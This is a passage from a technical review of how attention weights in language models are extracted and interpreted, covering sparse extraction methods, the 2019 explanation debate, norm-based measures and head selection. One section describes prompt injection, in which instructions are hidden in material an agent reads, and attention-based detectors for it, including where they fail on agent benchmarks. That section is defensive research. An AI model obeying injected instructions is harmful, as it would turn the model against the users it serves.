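The same algebra makes it possible to compare two attention patterns, for instance from a large model and a smaller one trained to imitate it. A standard measure of the difference is the KL divergence. If the patterns have weights $a$ and $b$, scores $s$ and $t$, and log-sum-exps $l^a$ and $l^b$, then for each query position

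$$\sum_j a_j \log\frac{a_j}{b_j} = \sum_j a_j(s_j - t_j) + l^b - l^a.$$

Liu's team showed how to compute this in one pass without storing either pattern, up to 43 times faster than ordinary PyTorch code.

Newer versions of FlashAttention use the same principle. According to *AVO* (2026), FlashAttention-4 still keeps a running maximum and sum on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) subtracts a fixed number $c$ instead of the running maximum and saves the inverse of the denominator, so a weight is $e^{s_{ij}-c}$ times that inverse. Anyone who writes a second pass needs to check which of these quantities the first pass saved.

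### Keeping only the large weights

Another approach keeps only the individual weights above a threshold. Blum and colleagues' FlashInspect, a modified FlashAttention, does this in a single pass. After each block, it computes each key's share of the attention among the keys seen so far. Later keys can only reduce that share, so FlashInspect can safely drop any key already below the threshold. In the example above, the key with a score of 1 has a share of 0.73 after the first block and 0.09 at the end. With a threshold of 0.1, FlashInspect would keep this key after the first block and remove it in a final check.

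With a threshold of 0.01, no row can keep more than 100 weights, however long the text is. The method works well for heads that concentrate on a few tokens but poorly for heads that spread their attention, and it would record nothing for a head that attends equally to 100,000 tokens.

Rosser, Redondo García and colleagues (2025), in *Stream*, go further and avoid computing most of the scores. They designed their algorithm for texts of 100,000 tokens or more on consumer GPUs. For each head, it estimates which parts of the text matter most to which others:

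1. It divides the text into blocks, for example of 32 tokens (about a sentence) or 128 (about a paragraph).
2. For each block of queries, it divides the earlier text into $k$ ranges and splits each range in half.
3. It scores each half by the largest query-key product in that half's first available block, and keeps the $k$ best halves.
4. It splits those again and repeats until each range is a single block.

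The search produces a sparse mask that lists $k$ key blocks for each query block. With 32-token blocks, a 100,000-token text has 3,125 blocks and the search takes about 12 rounds. For a text of $T$ tokens, time grows in proportion to $T \log T$ and memory in proportion to $T$. The search is approximate because it evaluates each range by its first block. If a range starts with something irrelevant, the algorithm can discard an important sentence that comes later in it.

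To check a mask, Rosser's team runs the model with attention restricted to the blocks in it. They look for the smallest $k$ at which the model still produces the same two consecutive tokens as it does without the mask. Each trial takes less time than two ordinary passes, and a binary search keeps the number of trials low. Matching two tokens is a weak test, but in their experiments a model that passed it usually reproduced the whole output. They leave the first three layers unpruned because attention there is more spread out.

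On reasoning texts of 3,000 to 10,000 tokens from a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the masks removed 97 to 99 per cent of the links between tokens. Blocks that received unusually heavy attention from later text still stood out. In a second experiment, Gemma 3 1B had to find a "needle", a fact hidden in a long text. Here the masks could drop 90 to 96 per cent of links. For a 1,000-token text, the model succeeded with six key blocks per query block and failed with three. Subtracting one set of masks from the other revealed two routes by which the needle's information seemed to reach the output.

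The masks took 28,000 to 68,000 times less memory than the full weights. Much of this reduction comes from storing one number per 32 × 32 block, which alone reduces memory by a factor of 1,024. A second pass could compute exact sums for all the blocks. For 100,000 tokens, the sums would take about 20 MB per head, or 100 GB for all 5,120 heads of the 70-billion-parameter Llama. That is feasible on a server, so Stream is most useful when computing every score is too slow or hardware is limited.

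The published case studies also stop at 20,000 tokens, well short of the intended lengths. The heads that stood out changed with the length of the text. Pruning made the model worse at finding needles near the end of long texts, with failures above 8,000 tokens. Rosser and colleagues explain that later queries have more keys to choose from, so a fixed $k$ removes a larger share of them. They make no causal claims, and acknowledge that Stream ignores the MLPs and the residual stream, that their code is slow, and that Stream has not yet led to a new discovery.

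### What newer attention designs leave to extract

All these methods assume that each head has queries and keys for the whole text and applies a softmax to their scores. Many current models have some layers where this is not true.

Grouped-query attention requires the least change, since every head still has its own attention weights. The software only has to match each head to the right set of shared keys.

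Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 use, compresses a token's keys and values into one short vector that all heads share. Each head still has its own attention weights. If $c_j$ is the compressed vector, $W$ a head's key matrix and $q_i$ a query, then $q_i \cdot (W c_j) = (W^\top q_i) \cdot c_j$. During decode, software usually computes the right-hand side, which never produces the key $W c_j$, so a hook can't copy it. A researcher can instead save the compressed vectors and rebuild the keys later. In Kimi K2 these vectors have 576 numbers per token and layer, including a part that encodes position, and take up about 7 GB for 100,000 tokens. Volodichev and colleagues' code doesn't support the 192-number queries in these models.

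In a sliding-window layer, each token can attend only to a fixed number of recent tokens. Gemma 3 4B has 34 layers with eight heads each. Rosser and colleagues estimate that storing all its attention weights for 100,000 tokens would take 3.84 TB, though their figure of 20 GB per head gives 5.44 TB. Only five layers attend to the whole text, however, and the others have a window of 1,024 tokens, so the total is about 0.85 TB. Recomputed attention must use the same window, or it will assign weight to tokens the head couldn't attend to. An average over all layers understates attention to distant text, because most layers can't attend to it.

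DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-5 choose which earlier tokens to attend to as they run. Liu and colleagues describe a small extra component, the "lightning indexer", that estimates the importance of each earlier token so that the main attention can skip the less important ones. DeepSeek V3.2 keeps 2,048 tokens per query. Researchers who recompute attention for these models also need to save the indexer's choices, because a softmax over all the keys would give weights that the model never used.

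OpenAI's gpt-oss models add a learned number to each head's softmax denominator, so the weights on the tokens sum to less than 1. If a researcher leaves this number out, the recomputed weights will be too large. OpenAI calls the number an attention sink, although that term usually means a token, often the first, that receives much of the attention regardless of its content. *Memory Inception* (2026), which describes a way to steer models through their stored keys and values, lists these sinks among the differences that required changes for gpt-oss-120b.

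Linear-attention layers have no softmax weights to recover. In the simplest version, each head maintains a matrix $S_i = S_{i-1} + v_i k_i^\top$ and computes

$$S_i q_i = \sum_{j \le i} (k_j \cdot q_i)\, v_j.$$

The products $k_j \cdot q_i$ resemble attention weights, but they can be negative and needn't sum to 1. Recent versions also let old information fade and new tokens overwrite it, so a token's contribution depends on everything that came after it. Researchers can still record the matrix or the head output. In Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, 36 of the 48 layers are of this type, so only 12 have attention weights to extract.

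## What does an attention weight say about the model's computation?

Researchers who extract attention weights often want to know which parts of a text led to the model's output. A heat map that shades each word by its weight seems to show this, and such maps were popular well before today's language models. In 2019, three studies tested whether the shaded words explain the output.

### The dispute of 2019

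In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) trained models to classify texts, such as film reviews and hospital records, and to answer questions. Their main design used a bidirectional LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text word by word in both directions and produces one vector per word. A single attention layer took a weighted average of these vectors, and the model made its prediction from that average.

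If the weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance. Jain and Wallace compared them with two such measures. One was the gradient, which is how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in a word's input. The other was the change in output after deleting the word. On a scale where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation, the average agreement between weights and gradients was between 0.08 and 0.47, depending on the task. Agreement with the deletion measure was similarly weak.

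Different weights should also lead to a different prediction. But when the pair shuffled the weights among the words, many predictions barely changed, even where one word had held most of the weight. They then searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed a classifier's output by at most 0.01. For one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the alternative ones emphasised "was", yet the prediction was essentially the same. There were exceptions, such as hospital records that indicated diabetes, where shifting the attention did change the prediction, probably because a few words are enough to identify the disease.

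Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, erased attention weights by setting them to zero and rescaling the rest to sum to 1, then checked whether the predicted class changed. In models that attend to whole sentences, erasing the highest weight usually had more effect than erasing a random one, but in 84 to 90 per cent of documents neither erasure changed the predicted class. They then erased weights from the highest down until the class changed, and did the same in an order based on gradients. In every model that mixed context into its word vectors, the gradient order needed fewer erasures at least 1.6 times as often as the weight order did. They concluded that attention is a noisy predictor of importance.

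In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected that Jain and Wallace had changed the weights separately for each text, independently of the network that computes them. The average film review in the dataset has 179 words, and the classifier reduces them to one number, which means that many sets of weights will give the same result. Some of the tasks also didn't need attention. On one news dataset, giving every word the same weight lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, only from 0.964 to 0.960.

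For a fairer test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole models to copy the original predictions while using different weights. This worked, which partly supports Jain and Wallace, but the weights usually could not change as much as in the earlier test without affecting the predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter then transferred the weights to a simple model that sees each word in isolation. On film reviews, this model scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternative ones. The original weights therefore contained information about which words matter. The alternative weights matched the original ones on only one of the four datasets.

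Wiegreffe and Pinter describe attention as "an explanation; not the explanation". In their view, a second explanation doesn't make the first false if the aim is a plausible account of a decision, though they accept that it is a problem for anyone who wants the one faithful account. The two sides therefore disagree more about what counts as an explanation than about the experiments.

The low agreement with gradients is weaker evidence than it looks, because measures of importance often disagree with one another. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six of these measures in which the median correlation between two measures' rankings was below 0.5. Still, in Jain and Wallace's experiments, gradients and deletion generally agreed with each other more than attention agreed with either.

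### What carries over to transformers

These classifiers had a single set of weights per text, just before the output. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model has 5,120 heads, each with separate weights at every query position, and the residual stream carries information past all of them. Changing one head's weights may have little effect because other heads supply the same information, but changing weights in an early layer can alter the input to every later layer. The output is also much more detailed than a yes-or-no label, so it is harder to leave unchanged. The 2019 results, both negative and positive, therefore cannot settle the question for today's models. Serrano and Smith warned that models with many heads might behave differently.

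In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved that different attention weights can give exactly the same head output when a text is long enough. This result does carry over because it is algebraic. For example, if three tokens have the single-number values 0, 1 and 2, the weights 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 and the weights 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 both give an output of 1.

To produce a given output of $d_v$ numbers, a head's $n$ attention weights must satisfy $d_v$ equations, plus one more because they sum to 1. This leaves at least $n - d_v - 1$ independent directions in which the weights can change without affecting the output. Softmax weights are always above zero, so a small enough step in any of these directions keeps them positive. For the last token of a 100,000-token text in the Llama model, where $d_v = 128$, there are at least 99,871 such directions per head.

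The proof shows that two heat maps can differ without changing the output, but not that the model's queries and keys could produce the alternative weights. Brunner's team suggests subtracting the part of the weights that cannot affect the output, and calls the remainder "effective attention". In BERT, an earlier Google transformer with 64-number value vectors, raw and effective attention were identical for texts of fewer than 64 tokens and diverged as texts grew longer.

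### The length and direction of what a head copies

In the notation used above, key position $j$ adds the vector $a_{ij} W_O v_j$ to the head output at query position $i$, so its effect depends on more than the weight. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the length, or norm, of this whole vector:

$$\lVert a_{ij} W_O v_j \rVert = a_{ij}\, \lVert W_O v_j \rVert.$$

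Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.9 to a token whose vector $W_O v_j$ has length 0.1, and a weight of 0.1 to another token whose vector has length 5. The first token contributes $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$ and the second $0.1 \times 5 = 0.5$. A heat map of the weights would highlight the first token even though the second contributes more than five times as much.

BERT gives large attention weights to the separator tokens that mark the end of a passage, but Kobayashi's team found that these tokens contribute little because their vectors are short. The correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for separators and −0.06 for ordinary tokens. Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones, but their weights showed no such pattern.

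The team also tested the measure against human judgements of which German word corresponds to which English word. In the best layer of a translation model, picking the German word with the largest weight gave an error rate of 29.8 per cent, while picking the one with the largest norm gave 25.0 per cent. Averaged over all layers, the error rates were 68.5 and 60.4 per cent, so choosing the right layer mattered far more than using the norm instead of the weight.

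The correction takes little storage because the length $\lVert W_O v_j \rVert$ doesn't depend on the query position. The Llama model needs only one number per head and token, or about 1 GB for 100,000 tokens at 2 bytes per number.

Length alone ignores direction, and two long vectors can cancel out. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, therefore measure how far each token's vector points in the same direction as the output:

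$$c_{ij} = \frac{o_i \cdot (a_{ij} W_O v_j)}{\lVert o_i \rVert^2} = a_{ij}\, \frac{\lVert W_O v_j \rVert}{\lVert o_i \rVert} \cos\theta_{ij},$$

where $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between $W_O v_j$ and the head output $o_i$. These contribution weights sum to 1, but they can be negative. If one token adds a vector of length 0.5 and another adds one of length 0.3 in the opposite direction, the output has length 0.2. Their contribution weights are 2.5 and −1.5, which shows that the second token works against the first.

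Cunningham and Muça Cirone compared the measures on four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They ranked tokens by each measure, set the value vectors of the highest-ranked tokens to zero, and checked how much worse the model predicted the text. They did the same with the lowest-ranked tokens. If a ranking is good, removing the highest-ranked tokens should make predictions worse, and removing the lowest-ranked should have almost no effect. Raw weights did worst, multiplying them by length helped, and contribution weights did best at every removal rate. For this test they compared each vector with the combined output of all heads in the layer.

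The main comparison kept attention sinks because removing them would have distorted the results. All these measures also cover only a token's contribution to the output of one head or layer. That contribution can be large and still have little effect on the answer if later layers don't use it.

### A position is not a word

Heat maps label each position with the word there. The label is accurate for the first layer's input, but every attention layer copies information between positions. Brunner and colleagues point out that later heads attend to vectors that already combine information from several words.

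*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) gives an example with brackets. After a text that opens with "<" and continues "u , v", the model should predict ">". Attention in layer 1 seems to copy information about the opening bracket to the position of "v". Removing that layer's attention output at this position reduced the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.015. If a later head attends to this position, a heat map of its attention weights would highlight "v", although the head might be using the information about the bracket.

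Mixing may also explain much of the 2019 evidence. Jain and Wallace tested simpler models that processed each word separately before the attention layer, and found that agreement between weights and gradients was 0.48 to 0.84, well above the figures for the LSTM models. When Serrano and Smith removed the part of the network that mixes context into each word, ranking words by attention worked about as well as ranking them by gradients, or better. This suggests that in the models with mixing, the weights were informative about the vectors, but the vectors no longer matched single words.

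Brunner's team found that, in BERT, mixing between positions shrinks the original word's share of the vector at its position from layer to layer, but that this share usually remains the largest. Labelling a position with its original word is therefore safer in early layers than in late ones. Attention rollout and relevance propagation are attempts to trace the mixture back to the original words.

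### Changing the weights of generative models

In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (July 2026), Dangal and Shakya tested whether shifting attention changes the behaviour of text-generating models. Average attention falls with distance. In GPT-2, a token 80 positions back receives 92 per cent less than one five positions back. Dangal and Shakya suspected that "function tokens" (articles, prepositions and punctuation) help carry information across such gaps. If these tokens do this through attention, giving them more attention should help.

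One experiment added a fixed number $\delta$ to the score of every function token before the softmax, in all heads and layers. At the highest setting, $\delta = 2$, the average attention weight on function tokens rose by 16 per cent in OPT-1.3B, from 0.0113 to 0.0131, and by 24 per cent in Llama 3.2 1B.

The expected improvement mostly failed to appear:

| Model | Effect of more attention to function tokens |
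|---|---|
| GPT-2 | No significant improvement |
| Llama 3.2 1B | No significant improvement |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Up to 5 percentage points worse, but from only two runs |
| OPT-1.3B | About 1.6 points better at 10–30 tokens, 0.3 worse at 40–90; roughly zero overall |

In another experiment, adding commas at clause boundaries harmed predictions less than adding random content words. In GPT-2, at a distance of 80 tokens, commas lowered the target word's probability by 0.007, and random words lowered it by 0.029. Dangal and Shakya conclude that function tokens matter because of what the model computes at their positions, not how much attention they receive. The comparison between commas and random words is imperfect because the random words were also added in random places.

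The study is a useful step beyond correlation, but its conclusion is stronger than its evidence supports. Dangal and Shakya confirmed the shift in attention only at a distance of five tokens, while many of the null results concern much longer distances. The shift is also surprisingly small, given that setting $\delta = 2$ multiplies a function token's weight by $e^2 \approx 7.4$ relative to other tokens. The starting value for OPT matches the study's average for all tokens at that distance, so the check may not have isolated function tokens. The percentages in the table describe changes in "degradation", which the paper formally defines only as the fall in attention with distance, so they may be only weak evidence about the models' predictions.

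A separate test measured behaviour by giving each model four facts about people with invented names and having it rank the right name above the other three. Guessing would succeed 25 per cent of the time. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B succeeded in 84 per cent of trials and Llama 3.2 1B in 58.5 per cent. Attention fell more steeply in the Llama model, which also did worse, although Dangal and Shakya present these results as evidence that falling attention doesn't predict retrieval. Both models became more accurate at longer distances, where average attention was lower. This supports their view better, but increasing the distance also changed the spacing between the facts.

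Other recent studies have found similar mismatches. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied instructions not to use a particular word. In cases where the model was strongly inclined to use the forbidden word, average attention to it was 0.011 when the model used it anyway and 0.012 when the model complied. Attention averaged over heads and layers could not predict whether the model would use the word, though attention from a single head might have.

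*Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) studied a transformer trained on number theory, whose inputs correspond to whole numbers. Swapping activations showed that the input for 31 had the largest effect on the output, yet it received almost no attention. The input for 11 was one of the two that received the most attention, but it was not among the ten with the largest effect. The attention weights did correctly show that prime-numbered inputs matter.

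The mismatch also appears in models whose layers attend to the outputs of earlier layers instead of to tokens. In one comparison in *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (2026), removing one source had five times the effect of removing another, although the first had less than half the second's average weight.

### What a raw weight can support

A raw weight is the exact share of one position's value vector that a head mixed into its output. If the weight is close to zero, that position contributed almost nothing directly to the head's output, unless its value vector was unusually long. The same information may still have arrived through another head or an intermediate position.

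Large differences between weights are a more reliable guide than small ones to which token contributed more. In the BERT head where vector lengths varied most, Kobayashi and colleagues found that the longest vector before weighting was about 13 times as long as the shortest. In that head, a token with a weight of 0.6 must have contributed a longer vector than one with a weight of 0.02, because the weights differ by a factor of 30. With weights of 0.3 and 0.1, either token could have contributed the longer vector. The range has to be measured separately for each model and head, and attention sinks need particular care because their vectors are often very short.

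Attention weights can also serve as input to a detector. For example, *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that attention patterns can be used to distinguish a model's correct outputs from its incorrect ones.

Showing that the output depended on a head or position requires an intervention. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review, describes how the 2019 dispute helped move researchers from looking at heat maps to ablating heads. Ablations can also mislead, so *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) recommends comparing the chosen heads with random heads and with others from the same layer, on texts that were not used to choose them. The outcome measure must also have room to fall. In the paper's experiment on GPT-2 small, ablating the chosen heads seemed to reduce performance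 more on a copying task than on an arithmetic task. However, ablating random heads produced a gap at least as large often enough that chance remained a reasonable explanation (p = 0.078, and 0.274 in a rerun).

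## What is lost when attention is averaged over heads?

The Llama model has 5,120 heads, too many to read a separate heat map for each, so researchers often merge them into one map, usually by taking their mean. The mean takes little computation, but it doesn't show which head attended to which token.

### Mean, maximum and selected heads

Let $a_{ij}^{h}$ be the attention weight $a_{ij}$ in head $h$. For $H$ heads, the three common ways to pool them are

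$$\text{mean: } \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h} a_{ij}^{h}, \qquad \text{maximum: } \max_h a_{ij}^{h}, \qquad \text{selected heads: } \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{h \in S} a_{ij}^{h},$$

where $S$ is a small set of heads that the researcher has chosen beforehand. Software defaults differ. PyTorch's built-in attention module returns the mean over a layer's heads unless the user turns this off, while Hugging Face Transformers returns each head's weights separately.

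Very different heads can have the same mean. Here are three pairs of heads that attend to a text of three tokens:

| Pair | Head 1 | Head 2 | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised | (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) | (0.05, 0.05, 0.9) | (0.475, 0.05, 0.475) | (0.9, 0.05, 0.9) |
| Swapped | (0.05, 0.05, 0.9) | (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) | (0.475, 0.05, 0.475) | (0.9, 0.05, 0.9) |
| Split | (0.475, 0.05, 0.475) | (0.475, 0.05, 0.475) | (0.475, 0.05, 0.475) | (0.475, 0.05, 0.475) |

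The mean is the same for all of these pairs. The maximum shows that the heads in the "split" pair are less focused, but it doesn't show which head attends to which token.

The mean also makes attention look more spread out than it is. Each specialised head has an entropy of 0.39, while their mean has an entropy of 0.86. In a layer with many heads, the mean can almost hide a single strong link. If one of 64 heads gives a token a weight of 0.8 and the others give it 0.001 each, the mean is 0.013. The maximum would keep this link, but it can overstate attention, because with thousands of heads almost any token may get a high weight from one of them.

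The model never computes this mean, because each head has its own value vectors and its own part of the output matrix. Suppose head 1 can copy one unit of "name" from the first token, head 2 can copy one unit of "date" from the third, and neither copies anything from the other tokens. The specialised pair adds 0.9 of each to the residual stream, the split pair adds 0.475, and the swapped pair adds 0.05. These outputs differ by up to a factor of 18, although the mean weights are identical. The mean would determine the output only if all heads shared the same value vectors and output matrix.

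Heads can also lower accuracy on a task. In *SEAL*, Lee, Seok and colleagues (2025) removed one head at a time from LongChat-7B, a model for long texts, while it looked up numbers in a long list. Depending on the head, accuracy rose or fell by about 20 per cent or more. They then weakened the heads whose removal had raised accuracy, scaling each to 0.9 of its normal strength, and accuracy at 31,000 tokens rose from 32 to 56 per cent. A mean over heads gives helpful and harmful heads equal weight.

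Researchers can often avoid pooling heads by reducing another axis first. For example, the share of attention that goes to the prompt is one number per head, so storing it for all 5,120 heads takes only 10 KB per query position. Researchers can then average these numbers later without losing the per-head values, which can't be recovered from the average.

### Heads that follow the reasoning

*From Reasoning to Answer* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) examined attention both averaged over heads and in separate heads. It studied three small models distilled from DeepSeek R1, meaning that they were trained to imitate it. These models write out their reasoning before answering, and the study aimed to find out whether the answer draws on that reasoning. When attention was averaged over all layers and heads, a substantial share of the answer tokens' attention went to the reasoning, though more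 went to other answer tokens.

To see which heads were responsible, the team measured how much attention each head gave from the answer to the reasoning, using 100 texts per model from a set of maths problems. They named the ten highest-scoring heads "reasoning-focus heads". Most were in the middle of the network, in layers 8 to 16 of the 8-billion-parameter Llama version, 14 to 22 of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen version, and 12 to 20 of the 1.5-billion-parameter one. The reasoning-focus heads overlapped very little with each model's top ten induction heads and top ten retrieval heads. On a second dataset of everyday requests, eight of the top ten heads were the same.

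The total attention a passage receives is a crude criterion because it favours long passages. A head that spreads its attention evenly will give 90 per cent of it to a passage that makes up 90 per cent of the text. The team found high-scoring heads of this kind in early layers, such as head 22 in layer 0 of the Llama version. In the middle-layer heads they examined, attention moved along the reasoning as the model wrote its answer, often stopping near words such as "wait" that introduce a check.

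Averaging over heads can hide the likely source of an error. In one example, the 1.5-billion-parameter model had to simplify $4(3r^3 + 5r - 6) - 6(2r^3 - r^2 + 4r)$ and write the result as $Ar^2 + Br + C$. The answer is $6r^2 - 4r - 24$, but the model left out the −24 after writing "C is 0" in its reasoning. Averaged over all heads, the attention from this statement went mostly to nearby words. Head 2 in layer 16, a reasoning-focus head, instead attended strongly to an earlier remark, "But $0r^3$ is just 0, so we can ignore that", giving it about five times as much attention as the average head did. The error apparently came from confusing the vanished $r^3$ term with the constant.

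This diagnosis is plausible, but it rests on one case. The reasoning-focus heads also attended to the correct −24, so their attention doesn't explain why the model used the wrong number. Zhang, Lin and colleagues suggest that the MLP after the attention step may have been involved. They did show that answers depend on the reasoning, because swapping the residual stream at a key reasoning token moved the output up to about halfway from one answer to the other. However, they didn't ablate the reasoning-focus heads, so the experiment doesn't show that these heads carried the information.

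### Retrieval heads

Retrieval heads copy information from a long text into the answer. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, found them by hiding a "needle" sentence in unrelated text and asking about it. Each time the model writes a token, they check where each head's largest attention weight falls. If it falls on the same token inside the needle, they count that token as copied by the head. The head's retrieval score is

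$$\frac{\text{number of needle tokens the head copied}}{\text{number of tokens in the needle}},$$

so a head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. They averaged this score over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, and classed every head above 0.1 as a retrieval head.

The paper puts the result at fewer than 5 per cent of heads, although the detailed range is about 3 to 6 per cent. Between 45 and 73 per cent of heads scored zero. When the team disabled the 50 highest-scoring heads, every model's score on new needle tests fell below 50 per cent. Disabling 50 random heads had a much smaller effect.

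This score only rewards literal copying, and a head that finds a relevant passage without copying its words can score zero. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, therefore score heads by how much attention the question gives to the relevant passages:

$$\mathrm{QRscore}_h = \frac{1}{|q|} \sum_{i \in q}\, \sum_{j \in D^*} a_{ij}^{h},$$

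where $q$ is the set of question tokens and $D^*$ contains the tokens of the passages that hold the answer. They average the score over about 100 realistic examples and keep the top 16 heads, or 1 to 2 per cent of the total, in models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

The chosen heads can then work as a search engine. For each passage in a new text, the software averages the attention that the passage receives from the question over the 16 heads. It subtracts the attention the passage receives when the question is just "N/A", which corrects for passages that attract attention whatever the question is. The team compared several sets of heads on LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions about long chat histories. The figures are the percentage of relevant messages found:

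| Heads averaged | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 16 random heads | 59.8 | 57.2 |
| All heads | 73.2 | 67.1 |
| 16 retrieval heads | 81.5 | 70.7 |
| 16 query-focused heads | 85.6 | 83.2 |

Selecting heads clearly helped, but the mean over all heads still did much better than 16 random heads, so it's a reasonable fallback when there is no good way to choose. The comparison slightly favours the query-focused heads because the team chose them using other questions from the same benchmark. With heads chosen on a different dataset, the results were 83.9 and 80.2.

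*DySCO* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which shares some of its developers with this work, uses the same heads to help a model while it writes. At each step, it averages the selected heads' attention to find the most relevant tokens, then raises the attention that every head gives to those tokens. On a task that involves tracing a path through a 16,000-token list, this improved Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 19 to 33 per cent, while the same method with random heads reached only 20. On a more realistic reading benchmark, accuracy rose from 43.4 to 51.2 with the selected heads and to 47.0 with random ones, so nearly half of that gain didn't depend on choosing the right heads.

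### One score from a few heads

Attention Tracker uses selected heads to detect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the material a model is processing, such as an email. Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Tracker*, observed that during such an attack some heads shift their attention from the original instruction to the injected one. The detector works like this:

1. The developers generate 30 harmless sentences and make an attack version of each by adding a simple injected instruction.
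2. For every head, they measure the total attention from the prompt's last token to the original instruction. They compute the mean and standard deviation for the harmless texts ($\mu_N$, $\sigma_N$) and for the attacks ($\mu_A$, $\sigma_A$).
3. They keep a head if $\mu_N - k\sigma_N > \mu_A + k\sigma_A$, with $k = 4$. This requires a wide gap between the two groups.
4. For a new text, the software averages the kept heads' attention to the instruction. If this "focus score" falls below a threshold, it flags the text.

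The developers measured performance by AUROC, the chance that the detector rates a random attack as more suspicious than a random harmless text. Guessing gives 0.5. On one public dataset, the detector using Llama 3 8B scored 0.821 with all 1,024 heads and 0.986 with only the three or so (0.3 per cent) that passed the rule. A stricter rule, which kept about one head, lowered the score to 0.869.

Hung and colleagues report that the same heads work across datasets. Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, tested this on AI agents, which read long outputs from tools such as banking software. The detector's score, averaged over five models, was 0.97 on the original kind of short text but only 0.57 on AgentDojo, an agent benchmark. Choosing the heads using AgentDojo raised the latter score to 0.62.

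Part of the problem is that the rule keeps only heads whose attention to the instruction falls during an attack. In Qwen2 1.5B on AgentDojo, it rose in about 42 per cent of heads. Kawasaki and Lee therefore kept all heads and gave each one a weight that is roughly

$$w_h = \frac{\mu_A - \mu_N}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_N^2},$$

which is positive for heads whose attention to the instruction rises and negative for those whose attention falls. This scored 0.94 when they computed the weights on AgentDojo, but only 0.62 to 0.65 when they used other datasets. The exact figures are uncertain because they used only 51 AgentDojo samples. Still, a few selected heads that work well on short texts can clearly be the wrong ones for agents.

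### When heads agree

Averaging loses less when heads mostly attend to the same tokens, and Wang, He and colleagues (2025) found in *ProxyAttn* that they often do. They gave Llama 3.1 8B an 8,000-token text and listed the 1,024 tokens that one head attended to most. Other heads in the same layer also gave most of their attention to those tokens, except in the first layer. A single ranking of tokens by mean attention worked well for individual heads. Heads differed mainly in how concentrated their attention was, with some attending only to the top-ranked tokens and others also attending to tokens far down the ranking.

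One method saves computation by averaging the queries and keys of all 32 heads in a layer into one "proxy head", then using that head's attention to rank blocks of text. It decides separately how many blocks each real head needs. On RULER, a benchmark for long texts, a Llama model using this method scored 90.2 while skipping about 69 per cent of the attention computation, compared with 89.5 for full attention.

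This is good evidence that pooled attention can identify the parts of a text that a layer needs, but weaker evidence that heads behave alike. The 1,024 tokens were an eighth of the text, and two heads could agree on that eighth while giving most weight to different words within it. Some of the agreement may also come from attention sinks and recent tokens, which many heads attend to strongly. The method also has to give each head its own number of blocks to restore one difference between heads.

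A fixed selection of heads also has limits, because a head's behaviour can change from one token to the next. In *Unveiling Simplicities of Attention*, Donhauser, Arnal and colleagues (2025) classed a head as "local" if at least 60 per cent of its attention went to nearby tokens and the first few tokens of the text. Some heads were almost always local, but others switched. With permanent labels, they could restrict up to 60 per cent of heads to local attention without harming benchmark results, compared with up to 90 per cent when they updated the labels for every token. An average over a fixed selection therefore includes many tokens at which some heads are not showing the behaviour they were selected for.

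### Would another researcher choose the same heads?

Choosing heads again on similar data usually gives mostly the same heads. Zhang, Yin and colleagues chose the top 64 heads using three separate samples of 128 questions, and any two of the resulting sets shared 50 to 57 heads. *Intrinsic Attention as Navigator* (2026) reports the same top eight heads in one layer whether they were chosen using 100 examples from one question-answering dataset or 250 from another.

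Changing the scoring method makes much more difference. Only 8 of the top 32 query-focused heads in Llama 3.1 8B were also among the top 32 original retrieval heads. *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking* (2025) uses a third method on the same model. Its top eight heads include three of the top eight query-focused heads and none of the top eight original retrieval heads. In *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026), two detectors that both look for copying from a needle shared 22 per cent of their heads in a Qwen model and 47 per cent in OLMo, an open research model.

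Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, separated these effects in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads images as well as text. They looked for the 100 heads that attend most to the part of an image that a question refers to, and changed one choice at a time:

| What changed | Typical number of shared heads, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (two halves of the same data) | 96–99 |
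| The collection of images | 84 |
| The type of question | 55 |
| The token positions whose attention they read | 49 |

A high overlap between the heads selected from two halves of a dataset shows that the sample was large enough, but not that the heads have a role beyond that test. The label "retrieval head" is meaningful only with the score and texts that define it. The same applies to other selected groups, such as "receiver heads", whose attention is concentrated on a few earlier sentences in a reasoning text.

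### Chance winners and random heads

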